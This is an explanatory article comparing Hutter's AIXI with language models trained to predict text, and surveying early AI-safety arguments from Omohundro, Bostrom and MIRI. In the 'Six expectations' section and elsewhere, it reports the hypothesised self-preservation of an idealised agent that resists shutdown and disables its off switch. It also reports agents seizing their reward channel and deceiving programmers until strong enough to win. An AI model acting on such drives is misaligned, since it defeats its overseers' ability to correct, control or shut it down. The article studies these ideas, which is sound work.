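# AIXI and Idealised Reinforcement-Learning Agents as Models of Advanced AI, Compared with Networks Trained to Predict Text

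## AIXI and text-trained networks: what each is

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that specifies its next action for every possible history of experience. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed it by combining a theory of prediction with a theory of decision. The predictor gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more weight to shorter programs. The decision rule selects the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. No machine can run AIXI because it requires unlimited computation, but researchers have used it to model what a very capable artificial intelligence might do.

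Companies did not derive the systems they have built from AIXI. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers first train it to predict text, most of it written by people, and then train it further by scoring what it produces. Its behaviour, unlike AIXI's, is not specified by a formula, so a theorem about AIXI need not hold for a language model. How much of the theorem carries over depends on what the two have in common.

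Ray Solomonoff published AIXI's theory of prediction in 1964. Hutter combined it with decision theory in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and published the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* in 2005. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still treat AIXI as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. They concede that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a combustion engine.

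### The loop between agent and environment

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, begins with a loop that runs in numbered cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent puts out an action $a_k$, such as a motor command or a line of text. The environment, meaning everything on the other side of the loop, returns a percept. Each percept consists of an observation $o_k$, for instance a camera image, and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. The history is the whole record so far: $a_1 o_1 r_1 a_2 o_2 r_2$ and so on up to the present cycle. A policy is a function that assigns an action to every history, and for mathematical purposes an agent simply is its policy. (Hutter's own letters are $y$ for actions and $x$ for percepts.)

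Hutter pictures the agent and environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Each machine's output tape is the other's input tape. Each also has a work tape that the other cannot touch, whereas no physical robot is separated from its environment in this way. The arrangement is symmetrical, so either machine could be the agent until Hutter adds reward. He explains that he adds it because humans will eventually be the environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

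The agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards from the present cycle $k$ to some last cycle $m$, $r_k + \dots + r_m$. The number of cycles in that sum is the horizon. Hutter gives the example of a series of chess games in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for each win and nothing in between. An agent with a horizon of one move has no reason to prefer one opening to another. If the horizon is much longer than a game, the agent maximises the sum by winning as many games as possible, as quickly as possible.

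This setting is broader than the usual one in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Practical methods mostly assume that the present state contains everything relevant to the future, and that states recur often enough to gather statistics on them. Hutter assumes neither. His agent's "state" is its entire history, which never occurs twice, so an agent that could learn only from repeated states would never learn. He has in mind a lifetime of about $2^{32}$ cycles and $2^{65536}$ possible pairs of action and percept, so the agent can encounter only a tiny fraction of the pairs.

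If the agent knew the true probability of every percept after every history and action, it could calculate the best action by working backwards. It would start from the last cycle, find the best final action for each possible history, use those values to find the best action one cycle earlier, and continue back to the present. Hutter says there is nothing remarkable in this part, which is standard decision theory. The difficulty is that the agent isn't given those probabilities.

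### Prediction when the source is unknown

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, use a small puzzle to show that a learner must favour some hypotheses before seeing any data if it is to do better than chance. A function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range, and it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0. But $19^{16}$ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the three data points, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0. A learner that starts by treating all functions as equally likely therefore learns nothing about the input 0, however many examples of other inputs it sees.

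Solomonoff's way of favouring them starts from programs typed at random. Take a universal Turing machine $U$, one that can imitate every other machine when it gets the right program, and feed it fair coin flips. The universal prior of a string $x$ is the probability that the output of $U$ begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $p$ runs over the programs whose output starts with $x$ (the asterisk stands for any continuation), and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Any particular program of $\ell$ bits has a chance of $2^{-\ell}$ of coming up, so each additional bit halves its weight. The sum includes only minimal programs, so that adding unused bits to the end of a program doesn't make it count again. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces this approach to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis that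 fits the evidence, and William of Ockham, who would have picked the simplest. The formula combines the two principles by including every hypothesis that fits and giving simpler ones more weight.

Solomonoff induction is prediction with this prior. After the string $x$, the probability that the next bit is 1 equals $M(x1)/M(x)$. In effect, learning consists only of removing from the sum every program whose output contradicts the data, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights.

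The quality of predictions is usually measured by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2, 3 bits if it was 1/8, and 0 bits if it was 1. Because probabilities multiply along a sequence, losses add up, and the total loss on $x$ is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole of $x$.

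The central guarantee has a short proof, which Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, sets out in three lines. Let $P$ be any rival predictor that a program can compute, and let $\ell$ be the number of bits that instruct $U$ to imitate it. A share $2^{-\ell}$ of all coin-flip sequences begins with exactly that instruction. On this share alone, $U$ produces $x$ with probability $P(x)$. So

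$$M(x) \ge 2^{-\ell}\,P(x), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad -\log_2 M(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 P(x) + \ell .$$

Solomonoff induction's total log loss exceeds that of $P$ by at most the length of $P$'s program in bits, however long the sequence is. If that program is 10,000 bits long, the extra loss averages at most 0.01 bits per symbol over a million symbols, and at most 0.00001 bits per symbol over a billion.

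The proof holds wherever the data come from, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that an adversary may choose them. The same reasoning covers simpler mixtures. A mixture that averages a list of predictors with fixed weights loses at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits to a member with weight $w$, so it loses at most 3 bits to a member with weight 1/8.

The proof does need a machine that can imitate all the others. Young's counterexample is a machine that copies its input to its output. When its input is coin flips, it gives every string of $n$ bits probability $2^{-n}$, including the string of $n$ zeros. On a long run of zeros it incurs one bit of loss at every step, while a machine that only prints zeros incurs none, so the gap between their total losses grows without bound.

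Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable probability distribution $\mu$ generates the data, the universal predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones. In Hutter's version, the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all time, total at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant. Here $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, is the length of its shortest program. Because the total is finite, the differences must approach zero. For the binary digits of $\pi$, which a short program can produce, the predictor's confidence in the correct next digit approaches certainty.

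All of this applies to a predictor that no computer can calculate exactly, and what counts as "short" depends on the choice of universal machine.

### From predicting to acting

A predictor of this kind only watches. In weather forecasting that is enough, since the forecast does not change the weather. In chess it is not, because what the player sees next depends on what the player does. Hutter's step in 2000 was to carry the universal prior over to the active case. The hypotheses become programs $q$ that read the agent's actions and print percepts, rewards included. Each program weighs $2^{-\ell(q)}$ as before, and these weights take the place of the true probabilities that ordinary decision theory requires. In cycle $k$, AIXI takes the action

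$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,\bigl[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- The last sum takes one complete course of events, past and future, from cycle 1 to cycle $m$. It collects every program $q$ that would print exactly these percepts in response to exactly these actions, and adds up their weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$. The percepts of cycles 1 to $k-1$ have already occurred, so a program that gets any of them wrong drops out for good.
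- The square bracket holds the total reward that this course of events would bring from now until the horizon.
- Each sum over $o$ and $r$ averages over the percepts that might come back in one cycle.
- Each "max" assumes that the agent will take the best action available in that future cycle.
- The "arg max" at the front returns the present action that starts the best plan.

The sums over percepts and maxima over actions alternate because the agent acts and perceives in turn. It will have seen the percept of cycle $k$ before it chooses its action in cycle $k+1$, so a good plan makes the later choice depend on that percept. The weights need not add up to 1, because dividing them all by the same positive number would not change which action scores highest.

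Hutter also proves that AIXI can be described equivalently as choosing among whole policies. For each policy that fits the history so far, AIXI averages the total reward the policy would collect in every environment program $q$ that also fits that history, with weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$. It then follows the policy with the highest average. As Genewein and colleagues stress, this means AIXI collects the most reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but not necessarily the most in any particular one.

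The programs in AIXI's formula output rewards in the same way as observations, so a hypothesis about the world is also a hypothesis about what increases reward. Reward is AIXI's only source of information about what its designers wanted. AIXI predicts rewards as it predicts everything else, then acts to maximise the predicted total.

Hutter has some justification for calling AIXI parameter-free, since he leaves open only the universal machine, the sets of possible actions and percepts, and the horizon. He considers the horizon the only important choice among these.

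### A worked example with two environments

AIXI sums over infinitely many programs, but two are enough to show how it weights them. If one candidate environment, Short, has a 3-bit program and another, Long, has a 5-bit program, their weights are $2^{-3} = 0.125$ and $2^{-5} = 0.03125$. Dividing each by the total of 0.15625 gives 0.8 for Short and 0.2 for Long.

The agent can take action A, which pays 0.6 in both environments, or action B, which pays 0.4 in Short and 1.0 in Long. With a horizon of a single cycle the expected rewards are:

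- A: $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.6$
- B: $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 1.0 = 0.52$

The agent therefore chooses A. Before acting, however, it might make an observation that has probability 1/4 under Short and probability 1 under Long. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives $0.8 \times 1/4 = 0.2$ for Short and $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$ for Long. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.5 each. A's expected reward is still 0.6, but B's is now $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1.0 = 0.7$, so the agent switches to B.

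The programs in Hutter's equation are deterministic, so a probability of 1/4 is represented by additional program bits. Short reads two further coin flips as bits, and only one of their four combinations leads to the observation. The version of Short consistent with the observation is therefore $3 + 2 = 5$ bits long, the same length as Long, so the two have equal weight.

A longer horizon changes the agent's behaviour even before any observation. Suppose the payments are exact and stay the same in every cycle. Taking B once then reveals which environment is the real one, since the agent receives either 0.4 or 1.0, whereas A pays 0.6 either way and reveals nothing. Over three cycles, A each time brings 1.8. Starting with B brings 0.52 on average in the first cycle, after which the agent knows whether to take A for 0.6 or B for 1.0. Each remaining cycle is worth $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times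 1.0 = 0.68$, and the total comes to 1.88. So with a horizon of three the agent tries B first, although B looks worse in the short run. (With a horizon of two the plans tie at 1.2.)

This result does not depend on an added bonus for curiosity. Genewein and colleagues similarly describe AIXI as exploring when the information it gathers will bring more reward later than it gives up now, and as stopping once it is sure enough of its surroundings.

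### Networks that predict tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. A token predictor is a neural network first trained to predict the next token in a text. It takes the text so far as input and outputs a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The network's adjustable numbers are its parameters, written $\theta$.

In pretraining, engineers take a very large body of mostly human text and adjust $\theta$ to make the total log loss small:

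$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_1 \ldots t_{i-1})$$

where $t_i$ is the token that actually stands at position $i$. This is the same penalty as in Solomonoff's bound, and the strongest formal link between the two kinds of system. Genewein and colleagues go further and regard pretraining as a resource-bounded approximation of the universal predictor, which is a claim for experiments to test.

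The predictors are produced in different ways, however. Solomonoff induction considers all programs at once and discards those whose predictions fail. Pretraining starts with a single network with random parameters and adjusts it by gradient descent. For a small batch of text, a computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with new batches an enormous number of times.

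A toy case with a vocabulary of two tokens shows what one training step does. The network gives probability 0.25 to the token that comes next in the text. Its last layer computes a score for each token, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum. Under log loss, a gradient step raises the score of the token that occurred in proportion to $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ and lowers the other score by the same amount. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of the correct token rises from 0.25 to about 0.28. In a real network the scores depend on billions of parameters that all contexts share, so a step prompted by one sentence also shifts the predictions for many others. The network generalises through this sharing, but the loss formula alone does not determine how it will generalise to text unlike any it has seen.

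Given a text, a pretrained network outputs a probability for each possible next token. Producing new text takes another procedure, called sampling. A surrounding program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

During pretraining, the network's predictions don't change the documents it is trained on, but when a program samples from the network, the network's outputs become part of its later inputs. As Hutter noted in 2000, AIXI's universal mixture assigns probabilities to percepts but not to actions, which AIXI chooses only by maximising expected reward. A token predictor assigns probabilities to all tokens, including those that will count as its own actions. Straight after pretraining, it continues a text the way such texts tend to go, whether or not anyone would approve of the result.

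Reinforcement-learning (RL) post-training changes this. Engineers give the network a prompt, sample several outputs, and attach a score to each. The score may come from human judges, from a second network that imitates such judges, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Gradient steps then make high-scoring outputs more probable. In the simplest version the parameters move in the direction

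$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,R \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{output})\,\bigr]$$

where $R$ is the score and the average runs over the network's own samples. Without $R$, the term inside the average is the one that pretraining uses to make a given piece of text more likely. The score acts as a multiplier that sets how hard to push, and a negative score reverses the push. Trainers often subtract a KL penalty, a cost for giving outputs probabilities that differ from those of a reference model, usually the network as it was before this stage.

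Reward shapes the behaviour of both AIXI and an RL-trained network, but in different ways. AIXI receives the reward $r_k$ as part of its percept, adds it to its history, and plans by summing its future values. In RL post-training, the procedure that updates the network's parameters uses the score, but the network itself need not receive it. The update rule neither requires the trained network to represent the score or aim at it nor prevents it from doing so.

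They also differ in where their knowledge comes from. AIXI starts with the universal prior and no data, then learns only from its own history. A pretrained network has already been trained on a large part of what people have written before anyone uses it. Young argues that Solomonoff induction in its usual form has no counterpart to pretraining. One could join the documents of a data set into a single long history, but their order might carry information that the documents themselves lack, for instance if someone had sorted them. He therefore puts weights on the universal machines and updates those weights on the data set. He proves that the resulting class of predictors is the same as the class of Solomonoff predictors.

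Ebtekar and colleagues deal with the same gap by letting every program read from a store of existing data, such as a snapshot of the web. A short command can then fetch the text of *Hamlet*, so anything in the store counts as simple. The resulting predictor's loss exceeds any rival's by at most, up to a constant, the information about the data being predicted that the rival's program contains and the store does not. This predictor is a closer ideal for a pretrained network than the original theory, which measures simplicity without such a store. It also differs from AIXI as Hutter defined it, and from the blank-slate learner that people usually associate with the name.

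AIXI never stops learning, because each percept removes some programs from the sum. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it then adapts only through the text in its context. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the practical weaknesses of current systems, along with very long contexts and robust planning.

Planning is the hardest part of AIXI to locate in a trained network. AIXI's equation specifies planning explicitly, as alternating sums and maxima, but a token predictor has no dedicated planning component. If it plans, it does so in its internal computation or in the intermediate text it writes before an answer. Developers can also add outside software that samples many continuations and selects among them. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far such software, or RL post-training, provides what AIXI's design requires.

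| | AIXI | Token predictor after pretraining | The same network after RL post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Highest expected sum of rewards up to the horizon | Lowest log loss on the next token | High scores for its own outputs, often minus a KL penalty |
| Source of knowledge | The universal prior and its own history | A large body of mostly human text | That text, plus its own scored attempts |
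| Where planning happens | In the equation, as alternating maxima and sums | In no dedicated part; possibly inside the network or in the text it writes | As after pretraining, sometimes with outside search software |
| Is reward an input? | Yes, in every percept | No; this stage has no reward | Usually not; the score steers changes to the parameters |

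## Why researchers reasoned from ideal agents, and what they expected

Some researchers used AIXI to reason about future AI, though they did not expect anyone to run it. They wanted an exact statement of the problem that a very capable agent solves, and hoped to learn from it about any machine that solved the problem well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to make advanced AI safe, argued for this method in detail.

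### Solving the problem with unlimited computation first

MIRI usually cited chess as a precedent for reasoning from ideal agents. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, and correctly argued that it hid a human player. But he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position before it. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by following every legal move and every reply until every possible game ended, then working backwards to the best first move. This tree of moves is finite but far too large to search. IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until 1997, and it needed several further ideas.

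In MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that the study of general intelligence was roughly where chess had been in Poe's time, when nobody knew how to write a chess program even with unlimited computing power. Shannon's later method of searching the full tree of possible moves was impractical, but without it programmers would have struggled to justify confidence in any shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein granted that engineers have often built things before anyone had a theory of them, but argued that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people.

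They did not think testing could replace theory, and cited a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell to show why. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search produced a circuit that used the board's tracks as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. If Bird and Layzell had tested designs only in a simulation without radio waves, they would not have discovered that this could happen.

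In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares turned the method into a test by asking which problems would remain unsolved even with a computer the size of Jupiter. Such a computer would make some problems easy to solve. Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A bounded version of AIXI, which considers only hypotheses up to some length, would become very good at answering. The box has to be indestructible because the program searches for whatever raises the score, and breaking the box open to set the score to its maximum would work better than answering.

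Soares then changed the goal to filling the universe with as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. No score now arrives from outside, so the program has to count the diamond in its own predictions. It can run each of its hypotheses to see which percepts come out, but the hypotheses are opaque, so it cannot find the carbon atoms inside them. Nobody knew how to write this program for a computer of any size, so Soares concluded that the field lacked a basic idea as well as computing power.

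Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard made a more modest case for ideal agents in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014). They compared the work to the study of spaceflight before Sputnik, when scientists used physical law to work out what rockets could do. They conceded that approximating AIXI might not lead to human-level AI. They valued AIXI because it was the first specification of intelligent behaviour across many domains that was complete enough to prove things about. Because AIXI is uncomputable, they relied instead on versions that a finite computer could run in principle.

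Supporters of the method acknowledged its weaknesses. *Unbounded analysis*, an unfinished reference article on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, warns that errors survive more easily when nobody can run the code. Theorists may also assume away the difficulty they meant to study. For example, they might explain how an agent could trust a smarter successor by supposing that the agent simulates the successor exactly, but the agent would then have to be larger than the successor. A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a forum post about the agenda, objected that safety and capability have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype helps enormously in thinking about safety. The reply was again that Shannon made great progress over Poe without a chess computer.

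However, the chess analogy supports less than MIRI needed. Deep Blue searched part of Shannon's tree, so Shannon's analysis of the whole tree was directly relevant to Deep Blue. AIXI's properties would be relevant to a real AI in the same way only if the AI's builders approximated AIXI's parts, or if training happened to produce something equivalent.

### Why a reward maximiser looked like the likely design

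In the 2010s, researchers had good reasons to expect builders to do roughly that. Shane Legg had worked on AIXI with Hutter before he co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought. According to Soares, DeepMind's founders saw the completion of Legg's doctoral thesis as one of four signs that it was time to start work on general AI. The thesis showed that theorists knew how to solve reinforcement-learning problems in principle. Soares added that DeepMind was not trying to implement AIXI, just as Deep Blue's engineers had not tried to compute the full game tree.

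DeepMind's best-known results also came from reinforcement learning in games. Its networks learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players. AlphaGo had first learned from records of human games, but a year later AlphaGo Zero surpassed it after learning only from games against itself. To someone who had AIXI in mind, this looked like a trend towards reward and search, with less and less human knowledge. Even people worried about AI disagreed about how much it showed. In a later discussion with Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, Paul Christiano told Yudkowsky that he overestimated how big a jump AlphaGo had been.

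Board games also suit such a design unusually well. The rules define the pieces and what counts as winning, so programmers can specify the goal exactly and Soares's diamond problem does not arise.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a more general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). It rests on the economic notion of a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. In the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person will travel in circles, wasting time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. A standard theorem in economics implies that an agent can avoid such losses only by behaving as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function.

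Markets and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that rivals are already exploiting. Omohundro argued that a machine able to rewrite itself would look for all of its own inconsistencies. He said it made no difference whether engineers built the machine from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

The argument shows that an agent would behave as if it had a utility function, but not that it would contain one. Omohundro therefore added that a machine planning to modify itself must first make its goals explicit, or later versions might not serve them. He also said that the machine would remove an inconsistency only if doing so did not take too many resources. In a complicated world, many inconsistencies may remain, since checking every preference against every other takes a great deal of computation.

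### Goals and knowledge as separate parts

AIXI and Omohundro's rational machine both keep the agent's goals separate from its knowledge. In Hutter's equation, the weighted programs predict what will happen, and the expression in square brackets adds up the rewards. A theorist can replace the rewards with another quantity without changing the predictor. Muehlhauser and Hibbard mention variants of AIXI that do this by maximising a utility function of their observations and actions.

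The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He defended what he called the orthogonality thesis, that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine might use great skill to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom noted that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal would be easy, even for someone who knew how to build the rest of it.

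Bostrom listed three methods for predicting what a machine would do, even if designers could give it almost any goal. The first is to assume the designers gave it the goal they intended. The second is to expect a machine copied from a human being to inherit human motives, and his example was a detailed computer simulation of a particular brain. The third is to work out which intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, would help with nearly any goal. He did not discuss a network trained to predict what millions of people had written, which copies no single person but isn't a blank slate either. For machines unlike us, only the third method remained, and much of the literature on AI risk used it.

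### Six expectations

These arguments yield six expectations specific enough to compare with the systems companies later built. Each appears in at least one text from 2015 or earlier, before the first large language models, though some began as remarks about an ideal agent rather than forecasts.

1. An advanced AI could acquire its abilities without human data. AIXI starts with none, and Hutter presented it in 2012 as a complete mathematical model of a superintelligent agent. Yudkowsky (2015), in a reference article on AIXI, wrote that to a first approximation it could work out every ordinary problem that a human being or an "intergalactic civilization" could solve. Neither of them was forecasting how laboratories would train their machines. AlphaGo Zero later made a practical version of the idea look plausible.

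2. Its decision procedure would be short, readable and separate from its model of the world. Hutter's equation fits on one line, and according to *Unbounded analysis* a simple Python program would behave superintelligently if it had enough computing power and a perfect barrier between itself and its environment. The nearest thing to a forecast came from Omohundro. He accepted that programmers might at first bury a machine's goals in some complicated algorithm, but expected the machine to make them explicit as it improved itself.

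3. It would have a fixed goal, which could have been almost any other. That the goal could have been different is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It would stay fixed because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, and so has reason to prevent changes. Bostrom and Omohundro both allowed exceptions. An agent might change its goals to make a promise or a threat credible to others, or to save the cost of storing a part it never expects to use.

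4. If its designers trained it on reward, it would pursue the reward signal literally. Soares and Fallenstein expected the agents that collect the most reward to be the kind that seize their own observation channel, rather than the kind that do what the reward was meant to encourage. Punishing such attempts, they thought, would only teach the agent to deceive its programmers until it was strong enough to win. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom likewise described the final goal of a reinforcement-learning agent as constant, namely to maximise future reward. Omohundro made the outcome depend on the wording. A chess robot built to increase the number in its register of games won would simply increase the number, while one whose utility function referred to actual wins would have no reason to. Several theorists turned the expectation into proofs about idealised agents.

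5. It would resist being switched off and would seek resources. A chess robot that someone has turned off plays no more chess, so by its own standard almost any outcome is better. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this reasoning, whereas people in his audiences had stood up red-faced to shout at him. The robot would also want computers, and, as he suggests in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), money for chess books and tutors. An article in Scientific American has the same argument about a robot sent to fetch coffee, which would have an incentive to disable its own off switch.

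6. Its concepts and motives would be foreign to humans. Soares and Fallenstein asked how a goal stated in terms of atoms could survive in a machine whose model of the world was written in quantum physics. They also imagined teaching a machine human values from examples labelled good and bad. If the good examples showed happy people, the simplest rule that fitted them might be that humans value human-shaped things that look happy, and the machine might build animatronic dolls. On motives, Bostrom thought an AI could be far less like us than a space alien, because the alien would at least have evolved.

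Some of the six expectations could hold even if others failed. The argument about shutdown requires only an agent that plans ahead for some goal, so it could still apply to a network full of human knowledge with no readable decision procedure. The prediction that an agent will literally pursue reward concerns only one kind of goal. A machine that ignored its reward signal and worked steadily for something else in the world would be evidence against the fourth expectation and for the third.

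### What later critics attributed to the field

After large language models became the leading systems, writers on AI safety forums began to describe what earlier researchers had supposedly assumed. In one common account, those researchers expected a machine's decision process to be separable from its knowledge, to be readable by people, and to approach a mathematical ideal as the machine grew more capable. Critics also coined the term "wrapper mind" for an agent whose abilities all serve a goal that nothing it learns can change, and they often cited AIXI as the standard example.

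The earlier texts only partly support this. Omohundro predicted that machines of every design would converge on one architecture with an explicit utility function, but Soares and Fallenstein did not. They wrote that systems built from "poorly understood heuristics" might become superintelligent without anyone quite understanding why, and that people would then be unlikely to align them with human interests. Soares observed in 2015 that researchers were already extending the abilities of deep neural networks without a theory of why they worked. MIRI's position was thus conditional. If a machine's makers were to trust it, they would need to understand its design. An opaque network that stayed reliably safe at superhuman ability would refute this position, but the arrival of powerful opaque networks does not.

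AIXI is also an awkward example of a wrapper mind, because it has no stored utility function, only the rewards in its percepts. One would change its goal by changing the source of the reward, without altering the agent.

Not everyone who wrote about AIXI recommended it as a model. Soares and Fallenstein used it largely to show what was missing, above all a theory of agents that are part of their environment. They also criticised Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which is based on AIXI's setting and scores agents by the reward they collect, because an agent could score well by taking over its own inputs. *Unbounded analysis* praises AIXI highly, but partly as an example to study, because it was the first agent defined completely enough to show exactly where its aims departed from its designers'. The paper adds that if the agent might drop an anvil on its own head, nobody can write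 the program, even with unlimited computing power.

*The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, a forum essay written by a specialist in the theory during the language-model period, confirms this use of AIXI and describes an advantage of it. Because AIXI pursues only an explicit reward signal, it is hard to fool oneself into thinking it friendly. The essay also defends AIXI as a guide to present systems, arguing that a pretrained network is close to a black-box predictor. It concedes, however, that reinforcement learning produces a policy with no explicit planning that an engineer could inspect.

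Doubts about the whole approach are also older than ChatGPT. In 2018 a blogger with a research group at Utrecht University dismissed the worry as fantasy in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*. The blogger took Omohundro to be describing the kind of AI that already existed, but Omohundro's argument was about machines able to model the effects of their actions on the world. Deep Blue would indeed have been a poor example, because it could not represent its own off switch. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected more broadly that studies of superintelligence typically cast AI as the mind of a rational agent pursuing a utility function, although theorists had first developed that abstraction as an idealised model of human decision makers.

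## Proofs about what AIXI can achieve, and their limits

Writers who took AIXI as a model of advanced AI often called it optimal, but it is optimal only in a narrow sense. It achieves the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. This follows almost directly from the definition, since AIXI uses the same weights to choose its actions. The result doesn't show how well AIXI does in the one environment it faces, or how much its behaviour depends on the choice of prior. Most later theorems on these two questions are unfavourable to AIXI.

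### The best average under its own weights

Legg and Hutter turned this average into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave each policy $\pi$ the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$\mu$ runs over the computable environments, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of $\pi$ in $\mu$. No environment may give more than 1 in total reward, which keeps the sums finite. The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which can differ from its difficulty. For example, an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

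AIXI has the highest possible score on the universal intelligence measure, because it maximises the weighted sum that defines the score. However, the score can't be used directly to test machines, because a computer can only approach its value in the limit, as Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

An agent with the best average can still fail badly in a particular case. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for saying yes, and the questioner keeps it if the player says no. After a few trials, an intelligent player says yes every time. But this questioner shoots anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. Legg and Hutter argue that yes was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew, and that someone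 not intelligent enough to see the pattern might have survived by luck.

No other agent could be best in every environment either. Two environments might differ only in what the first action does. In one, going left leads to full reward forever and going right leads to none, and in the other the results are reversed. The agent must choose before it has observed anything, so it fails in one of them whatever it does.

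Hutter proved a stronger result for cases where success is possible. It concerns a class of environments and the histories that some policy generates in one of them. If at least one policy would approach the best achievable reward from such histories, whichever environment in the class is the real one, then AIXI with a mixture over that class does so too. AIXI also learns to predict the results of its own actions with few errors. However, according to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), it generally does not learn the value of actions it never takes, and this causes much of the trouble.

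### Why no program can compute it

No computer can run AIXI exactly, however fast it is. The reason applies even to prediction alone. The philosopher Hilary Putnam found the argument in 1963 while criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction, and Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a short version.

No computable predictor is universal, in the sense of eventually becoming confident of the next bit in every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence on which it fails by repeatedly running the predictor on the sequence so far and adding a bit to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because a program generates it, but the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2. Its log loss is therefore at least 1 bit at every step, while a program that prints the sequence has no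 loss.

Solomonoff induction escapes Putnam's argument only because it isn't computable. A computer can approach the universal prior of a string from below by running more and more programs for longer and adding each program's weight once it prints the string. But no general method can rule out that a program which hasn't yet printed the string will print it later. A prediction is a ratio of two such sums, so the running estimate can move up or down, and Sterkenburg proves that no procedure approaches the predictions steadily from below. Adding a fixed rule for when to stop calculating and issue a forecast makes the predictor computable, so Putnam's construction defeats it.

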